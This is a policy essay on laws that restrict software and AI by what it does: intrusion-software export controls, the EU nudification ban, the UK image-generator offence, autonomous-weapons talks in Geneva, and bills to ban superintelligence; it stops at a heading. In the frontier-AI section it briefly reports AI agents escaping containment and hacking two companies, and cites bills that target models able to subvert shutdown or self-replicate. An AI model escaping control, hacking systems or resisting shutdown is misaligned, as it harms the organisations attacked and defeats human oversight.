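Governments have restricted some kinds of software according to what the software does since at least the 1990s, when they controlled exports of encryption programs. In 1998 the United States also banned tools designed to get around copy protection. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement introduced an export rule aimed at spyware. The arrangement, which then had 41 member states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Members require exporters to get a licence for anything on the lists, but the arrangement has no inspectors, and each government writes its own regulations and decides which sales to allow.

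In 2011 and 2012, activists and researchers linked European spyware to security services in Egypt, Bahrain and other countries. Britain proposed an export control, and in December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for "intrusion software" to their dual-use list.

### Intrusion software

The definition has two parts, and a program must meet both. First, someone must have specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. Second, it must do at least one of two things:

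- take data from a device, or change data on it;
- change the normal path of a running program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems and software for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technical know-how for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, which would have made a traveller with an infected phone an exporter of a listed item. They had in mind commercial spyware suites, in which a police officer uses a control panel to choose a target, send the infection and read the victim's messages.

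Security researchers objected that the definition also covered their work. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher usually writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to take control of a computer. A good exploit gets past the computer's defences and makes it run instructions from outside, so it meets both parts of the definition. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks, using tools that create and deliver such programs. The main difference between a test and an attack is that the computer's owner has agreed to the test, but the 2013 definition did not mention consent.

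The control on know-how caused the most trouble. For example, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a web browser might have needed a licence to explain privately to the maker's engineers in Germany how an attacker could exploit it. The exploit itself was not on the list, but the explanation of how to develop it could be. Export rules generally exempt published information, so the researcher could have published the same explanation without a licence, even though criminals could then read it.

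### The American rule

The European Union put the control into its export law within about a year. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule in May 2015 that would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that supported attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. American law also treats giving controlled know-how to a foreign colleague inside the country as an export, so a security team with members from several countries might have needed licences to share it in its own meetings.

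The bureau received nearly 300 comments, many of them hostile. Google said it might have to apply for thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That year, because of the legal complications, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where competitors would have shown it new flaws.

The bureau dropped the draft, and in 2016 the American government asked the other Wassenaar members for changes. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how that people share to report a flaw to those who can fix it, or to respond to an attack. They also narrowed the control on software to tools that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and exempted tools limited to installing updates with the owner's permission.

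The United States finally adopted the control in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. A broad exception lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without a licence. The exception is narrower for government customers in countries such as China and Russia. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer without the owner's permission. The American version therefore depends partly on who the customer is and what they intend, which the original definition left out.

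The control had some effect on the companies it was aimed at. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company. But this came after an intruder published the company's emails and customer records in 2015, revealing far more about its sales than export officials had. A licensing rule also permits any sale the government approves. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its control lists, and the Israeli defence ministry licensed sales of the Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

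On 16 October 2026, China, which is also outside the arrangement, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not foreign customers' access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. It also exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The draft would restrict who receives a technology, but Chinese developers could still build all 23.

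### The EU's ban on nudification systems

"Nudification" software turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, in early 2026. Grok was a general assistant that nobody had sold as a nudification tool.

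The EU responded by amending its AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence. The new ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

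Read alone, those words could cover almost any capable image model. A further paragraph narrows them. A provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the rule only in one of two cases:

1. Making such material is the system's "intended purpose".
2. The system's design, training or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to reliably prevent this and correct misuse.

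A user breaks the rule only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material.

A system is therefore illegal if its purpose is harmful, or if it is able to cause the harm and lacks adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or alter images. By that standard it is not a capability ban, because a company may build a model that could undress anyone in a photograph, and may keep it in its laboratory or sell it with adequate safeguards.

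A general image model that can produce realistic people is probably lawful if its maker offers it through a website that blocks requests to undress real people and blocks users who keep trying. The same model, with identical weights, is illegal without those measures. If another company builds an app on the model and advertises it for undressing classmates, the app is illegal because of its purpose. Calling it a "clothing try-on" tool would not make it legal, because the second case covers what a system foreseeably does.

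The second case also covers harmful abilities that nobody designed, which a rule modelled on the blinding laser protocol would probably miss. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had called for roughly this kind of ban. It argued that the law should target systems that allow such images without reasonable safeguards and leave other image generators alone, because making a provider liable for every conceivable use would cause serious problems.

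### How good a safeguard has to be

The regulation sets no figure for how often a safeguard may fail. Its operative text requires measures that "reliably prevent" the forbidden output, while the preamble accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A safeguard may meet one standard and not the other. Even a very good filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts would let through a thousand images if users made a million attempts. Those images could show a thousand different victims or the same victim a thousand times. Governments faced the same difficulty with the Raufoss round, when nobody would say how many explosions in a hundred shots were too many.

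The word "reproducible" makes the rule a little clearer. A single image probably doesn't make a system illegal, but a trick that works every time may well do so if the provider knows about it and doesn't block it. The provider also has a duty to correct misuse, so a regulator can report a working trick and check whether the provider blocks it.

Published weights are harder to deal with because the provider can no longer watch for misuse or add filters. The preamble says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. A provider is also not responsible for results that require "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. Retraining a published model on a few hundred pictures can be cheap and still change it a lot, so the original provider's responsibility could depend on what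 counts as "significant".

The ban does not cover cartoons, nudes of unidentifiable people, medical images made with consent, or edits that reveal no more of an already naked body. For child abuse material, it exempts police work and tests of whether a system complies. The AI Act as a whole also excludes systems that companies make only for military use. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the law, shows a similar exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a user, or "deployer", excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager at home who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph is a matter for criminal law.

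The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission has powers over AI built into very large platforms. National authorities handle most other cases. The Brussels Times reports that, in the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it.

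### The earlier list

The AI Act already banned eight practices, which ANSA's *AI Act bans come into force, EU guidelines for firms, states* (2025) describes as including manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. In outline, they are:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques so that they are likely to suffer significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect;
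- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone;
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data, such as faces, to infer their race, politics or sexual orientation;
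- identifying people live in public places for the police, with exceptions such as searches for missing persons.

According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, each case needs its own assessment, and the Commission's guidelines on the list are not binding.

Most of the eight bans depend on a setting or a purpose. Software that reads emotions from a face is illegal in a job interview and may be legal in a video game. The list covers live face recognition only when police use it, so a company may still make and sell the software. The ban on collecting faces from the internet comes closest to naming a technical function, because it describes how a system gathers its data. Under the nudification ban, unlike the others, the legality of a general system sold for innocent purposes depends on whether it has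 adequate safeguards.

### The British offence

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator". The term covers any thing "made or adapted for use for creating" such images or for helping someone to create them. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which should include a file of AI model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

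A prosecutor does not need to show that anyone produced an image. Retraining a general image model to make child abuse pictures is enough to commit the offence, and so is knowingly possessing a copy of the retrained model. In this respect the law resembles a ban on flick knives and comes close to a capability ban, but it still depends on what the model was designed to do. The original model could perhaps produce the same pictures with the right prompt, but its makers did not design it for that, so possessing it should remain lawful.

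The definition does not contain the word "solely", so a tool adapted for both child abuse images and lawful pornography is illegal in Britain. Including the word would have left a gap like the one in the British military manual's rule on explosive ammunition. People have a defence if they received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had. Further defences protect criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

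The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June. In late August, the official text still marked the image-generator offence as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The Act's commencement clause leaves the start date of most provisions to the Secretary of State.

A separate offence in the same Act covers nudification tools for pictures of adults. The government's summary of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply these tools, but not possessing them. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* includes image generators under intimate image abuse, so this offence has apparently taken effect.

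These laws describe the forbidden function in different ways:

| Rule | What triggers it | Who is bound | What is exempt | How a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar control on intrusion software | Exporting tools or know-how for software that evades defences and takes data or control | Exporters, under national law | Reporting flaws, responding to attacks, published material | Licence checks, leaks, study of infected devices |
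| China's draft list | Exporting a listed AI technology | Exporters | Online access, technology already public | Registration and licensing |
| EU nudification ban | A harmful purpose, or a foreseeable harmful output without adequate safeguards | Providers and professional users | Consensual, unrealistic and some medical images; research-only systems | Complaints, repeatable tests |
| EU's earlier list | Usually a purpose or setting | Providers and professional users | Varies by practice; military systems | Complaints, regulators' inquiries |
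| UK image-generator offence | A tool made or adapted for child abuse images | Anyone, including private individuals | Investigators, intelligence agencies, Ofcom, unwitting holders | Police investigations, seized devices |

### Enacted rules and the campaigners' red lines

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing rules could serve as a basis for the international "red lines" that campaigners want, which are mostly bans on dangerous capabilities. It covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the European Union up to 30 July 2026. None of the twenty has a frontier AI developer, so the United States and China are not included. The paper also excludes all rules on defence and national security.

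Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 address a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth (roughly five) of the capability prohibitions. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates and nine more from Australia and India. Nearly all the relevant documents from the Emirates are guidance or strategy.

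Only 43 per cent of the prohibitions in the survey fall within the six areas of danger on which the Global Call for AI Red Lines, one of the main campaigns, reports agreement. Most of these prohibitions deal with manipulation or the safety of children. The survey found only one prohibition on helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive hacking capabilities. Eight of the EU's bans, on practices such as collecting images of faces from the internet, fall outside all six areas, although they form the largest body of binding prohibitions in the survey.

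Governments addressing the same danger describe it differently. To address loss of human control over AI, Emirati ethics documents forbid systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a way to switch a system off immediately. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers not to proceed when the risk is too high. Schwab and colleagues found no common threshold among these four, and none of the 127 prohibitions specifies the level of capability at which it takes effect.

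About 56 per cent of the rules also don't specify who would detect a breach. The rest usually rely on the regulated company or body to monitor itself, and only about eight of the 127 name an independent monitor. Absolute bans are the most likely to lack a method of detection (27 of 39 name none), because many are in criminal statutes and ethics charters. The omission matters less in a criminal statute than in a charter, since the police investigate crimes without needing an instruction in each law.

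These counts measure how often governments have written something down, and they give a line in an ethics charter the same weight as a crime with a prison sentence. The countries were also chosen deliberately, not at random, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the shortage of binding capability bans is too large to be explained by the counting method. The survey's explanation is that prohibitions are most common where a country already had a suitable law, such as a criminal code or rules on online safety. This fits Crootof's finding that a weapon ban is more likely to succeed if earlier law already covers something similar.

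The British offence was easier to draft because statutes of 1978 and 2009 already defined a child abuse image, and the new Act refers to them. A jury can look at a picture and decide whether it meets the definition. Jurors could not judge a model that helps people make biological weapons in the same way, because the same explanation of how a virus spreads may help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Lawmakers would have to decide how much help a model may give before the ban applies.

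## Negotiations on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act excludes systems made only for military use, so it does not cover weapons whose software chooses what to attack. Governments are discussing those weapons in Geneva. Like the delegates of 1868, they are considering whether to give up one kind of weapon, or one way of using it, on humanitarian grounds, but this kind differs from other weapons in what its software does.

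### The forum

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which gained a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This rule gives the main military powers, which make and use these weapons, a reason to keep taking part, but it also lets them block any limits they oppose.

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on them. In 2021 the experts could not agree even on how to report their discussions, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told them to draw up elements of an "instrument", without saying whether it would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's account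 in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### What counts as autonomous

The American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, shows what the competing definitions would cover. In one mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless the operator intervenes, because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to react.

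The Israeli Harpy is a loitering drone, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari describes how the Harpy searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone breaks off its attack.

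The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons broadly in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". This definition covers the Harpy and the Patriot in automatic mode. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of 2023 also covers both, because it includes weapons that an operator supervises and could stop.

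China has proposed a much narrower ban. Its 2022 working paper, collected in UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), would ban only "unacceptable" weapons, which must have all five of these features: they are lethal, act without any human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Neither the Patriot nor the Harpy fits that description, and it is hard to think of a weapon an army would want that does, so China could support such a ban without giving anything up.

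The expert group's definition is closer to the Red Cross's. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its December draft, describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Delegates were still arguing about single words in September 2026. In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, Israel asked for the definition to cover components that operate together "to" identify and attack, while Britain, Norway and others wanted components that "can" do so. With "to", a government might argue that a drone with an unused autonomous mode was not an autonomous weapon. Belgium worried that adding "with lethal force" would exclude cyber weapons and less-lethal ones.

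The chair settled the first of these points before the group adopted its report. According to a UN transcript, he said for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted wordings based on design purpose or primary function. The blinding laser protocol, by contrast, covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind.

However, the definition excludes attacks in which the people carrying them out have chosen the specific target or group of targets themselves. Norway took a specific group to mean something like a particular convoy of enemy tanks on a particular road, not "enemy vehicles" in general. The definition therefore covers a Harpy sent to look for any hostile radar, but probably not one sent against a single radar that its crew had already picked. Whether it covers a Patriot probably depends on which mode the crew is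 using. Some delegations wanted the exclusion to apply only if the crew had also fixed the moment of the attack. China objected that armies have had target-triggered weapons since the First World War, and that this condition would extend the definition to many weapons that nobody considers autonomous.

### Prohibiting some and restricting the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes to ban two groups of autonomous weapons and restrict all others. The first group is weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The second is weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would ban the development or use of any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The quoted phrase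 closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines.

The Red Cross would allow the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but they may have got off by the time a drone arrives. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target in that time. The Red Cross also wants limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate.

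Under these rules armies could keep both the Patriot and the Harpy, though they would have to limit where and for how long a Harpy searches. People would still die by mistake, as three airmen did in 2003 when Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British and an American aircraft.

The proposal resembles what remains of the 1868 ban, which now forbids the use of exploding bullets against people but allows small explosive rounds against vehicles and aircraft. The reason is different, though, because a bullet from an autonomous gun causes the same wounds as any other. The ICRC argues that such a weapon would probably attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and that police forces and criminals might acquire it. The argument about surrender depends on how well machines recognise when soldiers are surrendering, so better software could weaken it.

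Sari raises a more technical objection. The Red Cross holds that people must make the legal judgements about an attack, and must do so before activating the weapon. But the law also requires an attacker to do what is feasible to check the particular object under attack. Someone can decide in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether the object a sensor later finds is a launcher or an ice-cream van. With a weapon like the Harpy, only the machine can make that check. Sari argues that if no machine may take part in a legal judgement, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which is not the Red Cross's position.

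He is right that the ICRC's principle implies more than the ICRC intends. But the lower risk of error can still justify both proposed rules, a ban on targeting people and a limit on targets to military objects, even if machines may do part of the checking.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The draft that the experts took into their last session contained neither the ban on targeting people nor the restriction to objects that are military by nature. Earlier versions had included the restriction. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

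Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the November review conference open treaty negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 states supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports.

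Russia, which proposed the 1868 ban on explosive bullets, told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that existing law already applies, that each state should choose its own form of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Turkey accepted the experts' report in September but said the report should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

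The conference ran past its deadline into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the draft text called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold explains that Russia objected to these words, but the meeting was closed, so he relies on what delegates told him. He also works for a group that wants a treaty. The news agencies report the same outcome.

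The parties agreed to develop an instrument by 2028, again by consensus. They did not decide whether it would be binding or prohibit anything. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat who took some comfort that the deadline was short and that a protocol "remains a possibility".

Løvold wants the states that favour a treaty to pursue one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Campaigners secured treaties this way on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A ban without them might still discourage smaller armies and exporters, but it would not bind the countries best able to build autonomous weapons.

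While diplomats are still negotiating, forces in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East have used weapons with some AI assistance. Activists say that a few drones have chosen and struck targets on their own, though not yet on a large scale. Israel's Rafael sells a guided bomb, the SPICE-250, whose software learns what a type of target looks like before a strike and then searches for a match. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for its drone efforts to begin work by October 2027, before the Geneva talks are due to finish. Lena Trabucco warns in her Hoover Institution essay that attempts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power.

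### A function that an update can switch on

Suppose an army buys 10,000 small armed drones with cameras. Each drone circles, marks possible targets on a screen and waits for an operator to choose one. Because a person picks the specific target, the drones in this mode probably fall outside the experts' definition. The army then sends out two software updates that leave the airframe, camera and warhead unchanged. The first changes one setting so that the drones attack vehicles without waiting for an operator, which makes them subject to the restrictions. The second adds the human figure to the shapes the software detects, and the Red Cross proposal would ban the drones altogether.

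An inspector who examined the drones before the updates would have found nothing wrong. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty prohibited only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, but Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement.

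Breaches would also be hard to detect in battle. In 1868 the parties could rely on the enemy to notice an exploding bullet, but a drone strike looks much the same whether a person or a program chose the target. A drone that still attacks when its radio link is jammed cannot be waiting for approval, but it may be finishing an attack that an operator ordered earlier. Jamming also gives armies a strong reason to switch the autonomous mode on. A government could keep the update ready through years of peace and load it on the first day of a war.

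The chair's emphasis on capability is a partial answer. If a drone already has an autonomous mode, switching that mode off does not take the drone outside the definition. It is less clear how to classify a drone that has suitable hardware but does not yet have the software. Counting it as autonomous would cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a good processor, while excluding it would let an army stay outside the rules until it installs the software. Removing the processor is unrealistic because drones also need one to navigate.

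Most of the other answers are rules about how an army runs its weapons. The December 2025 draft calls for these measures, among others:

- Commanders limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person's intervention, and people can deactivate it in time.
- The state tests the weapon in realistic conditions before using it.
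- The state reviews any modification that significantly affects how the weapon finds and attacks targets.
- The state investigates incidents that may have broken the law.

The requirement to review modifications covers updates, so both changes to the 10,000 drones would need a new legal review, and a test of the old version would no longer be enough. Under a later draft, a weapon's targeting functions should also be traceable, which in practice means keeping records. A log could record which software a drone carried, who approved the attack and what the sensors detected, and digital signatures could make later tampering easier to spot.

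These measures would help a government that intends to comply. Its officers could catch a faulty update, and its courts could find out who had approved an attack. Other governments would learn much less, because each state would test its own weapons, review its own updates and investigate its own incidents. The December draft does not provide for inspectors, and it says only that states "should" review modifications. Turkey stated for the record in September that nothing in the final report requires states to share source code or training data.

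Human approval can also become a formality. An operator with two seconds to accept each of the computer's suggestions may approve nearly all of them, and the log will still record a human decision. Under the draft, states should reduce this tendency to trust the machine, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of drones per operator. With such limits, investigators could at least check the records for violations, if a government gave them access.

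## Proposals to ban dangerous capabilities in frontier AI

The Geneva talks concern weapons, but other proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies sell these models to the public for ordinary work. A model that can help a student with chemistry homework may also help a terrorist make nerve gas. Campaigners and legislators have proposed banning some dangerous abilities, and in some cases banning any model above a certain level of general ability.

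In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, also called for slower development. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) gives three reasons for the change: AI agents had escaped containment and hacked into two companies' systems, people had tried to use Anthropic's model Claude for bioweapons research, and the public was increasingly anxious.

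### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to prohibit. Its six areas of danger include help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, manipulation and harm to children.

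The campaign's examples include both use bans and capability bans. One use ban would forbid giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons, while one capability ban would forbid developing systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission. The campaign wants robust enforcement but leaves the definitions and penalties to governments. With less than a month to go, governments have not reached an agreement.

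### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in early September that bills in the United States and Britain would ban superintelligent AI. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill, which would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

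Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of the bill, define it more broadly. A system counts if it meets either of two descriptions:

1. Its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" on "a broad range" of tasks, or it "can easily be modified" so that they do.
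2. It is able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which would include overthrowing or "undermining" the US government.

Nobody could develop or deploy such a system. Sanders and Casar would also pause "advanced AI development" until the new agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban and monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities throughout their life cycles. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities from other models.

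People who broke the rules or tried to evade them would face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

The word "match" lowers the threshold considerably. The leading models of 2026 already write, translate, program and solve mathematical problems better than most people. If "human" performance means an ordinary adult's, companies are probably already selling systems that the ban would cover. If it means the best specialist's in each field, a system could outperform nearly everyone and remain legal. "A broad range" is also unclear, since a system might beat experts at 40 tasks out of 50 and fail badly at the other ten.

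The description about disempowering humanity is even harder to apply, because nobody can test for that ability directly. The agency would have to judge whether lesser abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, would together be enough. "Undermining" a government is also much vaguer than overthrowing one. In context it should mean something serious enough to help disempower humanity, but a zealous prosecutor might apply it to a system that could only hack a federal agency.

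### Models that someone could easily modify

Drafters use words like "can easily be modified" because people can make a model do more than it does in a test. Without those words, a developer could comply with a ban by finishing the costly pre-training and stopping just before the cheap final stage that brings out the forbidden ability. It could also train the model to refuse harmful requests and then publish the weights, although anyone who downloaded them might undo that training. In 1932, Poland similarly wanted any ban on tanks to include measures against converting tractors. American gun law covers weapons that someone could readily convert to fire, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the law by leaving the conversion to the customer.

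Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't specify whose effort counts in judging how easily an AI model could be given a banned ability. A gunsmith can estimate how long a gun conversion takes and which tools it needs, but the effort needed to modify a model is much less definite. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training, and adding a banned ability would take another $200,000 and two weeks of work. At 0.04 per cent of the training cost, the change would be easy for the developer or a foreign intelligence service, but few private users have the money or expertise.

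A lawful model could also become illegal without being changed, if a researcher publishes a cheaper retraining method that makes it easy to modify. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of published weights. On a strict reading, the wording could cover many powerful models with published weights, unfinished models in laboratories, and finished models protected only by a filter.

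The EU's ban on nudification systems has a similar boundary. It does not hold a provider responsible for results that require "significant technical modification", while the Sanders bill would hold a developer responsible for results that require only easy modification. Neither text defines the difference by cost or time. A regulator could do so, for example by counting as easy any change that a competent engineer could make within a month for less than $1 million. These figures would be as arbitrary as the 400-gram limit in the 1868 ban, but developers would know which modifications to try before release.

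The bill would also let the agency require the removal of certain capabilities, and Sanders and Casar give "subverting shutdown commands" and "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" as examples. The second is hard to separate from legitimate security testing, because a model needs the same skill to break into a network with or without the owner's permission. The 2013 export control on intrusion software caught so many honest security testers for the same reason.

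The agency could insist on removing the capability, which would deprive defenders of a useful tool. It could instead accept a model that refuses to attack without authorisation, but the model would still have the capability. Drafters may like removal because it is milder than destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Whether engineers can remove a capability is a separate technical question.

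### Tests and off switches

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The proposal addresses specific dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that evade human control. It would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed systems that pose these dangers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. Testing before use is stricter than testing before sale, because a developer's own staff may work with a new model for months before customers see it.

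This is partly a licensing system and partly a ban. Its effect depends on how it distinguishes dangerous systems that may be sold after testing from those too dangerous to allow at all. If good safeguards can move a system from the forbidden group to the permitted one, the rule resembles the EU's nudification ban. It is a capability ban only if some abilities make a system illegal regardless of its safeguards.

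The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, uses computing costs and revenue, rather than abilities, to define which systems it covers. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, it would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut the system down completely. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order.

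An accountant can check both thresholds. However, the thresholds only determine which companies must keep an off switch, and a company with one could still develop any capability, at least until a regulator stepped in. As computing gets cheaper, the cost of the same training run will fall and may eventually drop below $100 million.

### The White House accord

The agreement that Mahmood criticised in early November is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of several technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The company leaders included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk.

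*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the steps in the accord are voluntary. Each company is to put "robust internal controls" in place, hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it.

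Mahmood adds that the companies are to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment. None of these steps bans a capability. If an auditor found that a model could design a nerve agent but that the company had suitable controls on it, the company would have kept its promise. The accord does not regulate autonomous weapons or legally bind the companies.

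### The case for naming the capability

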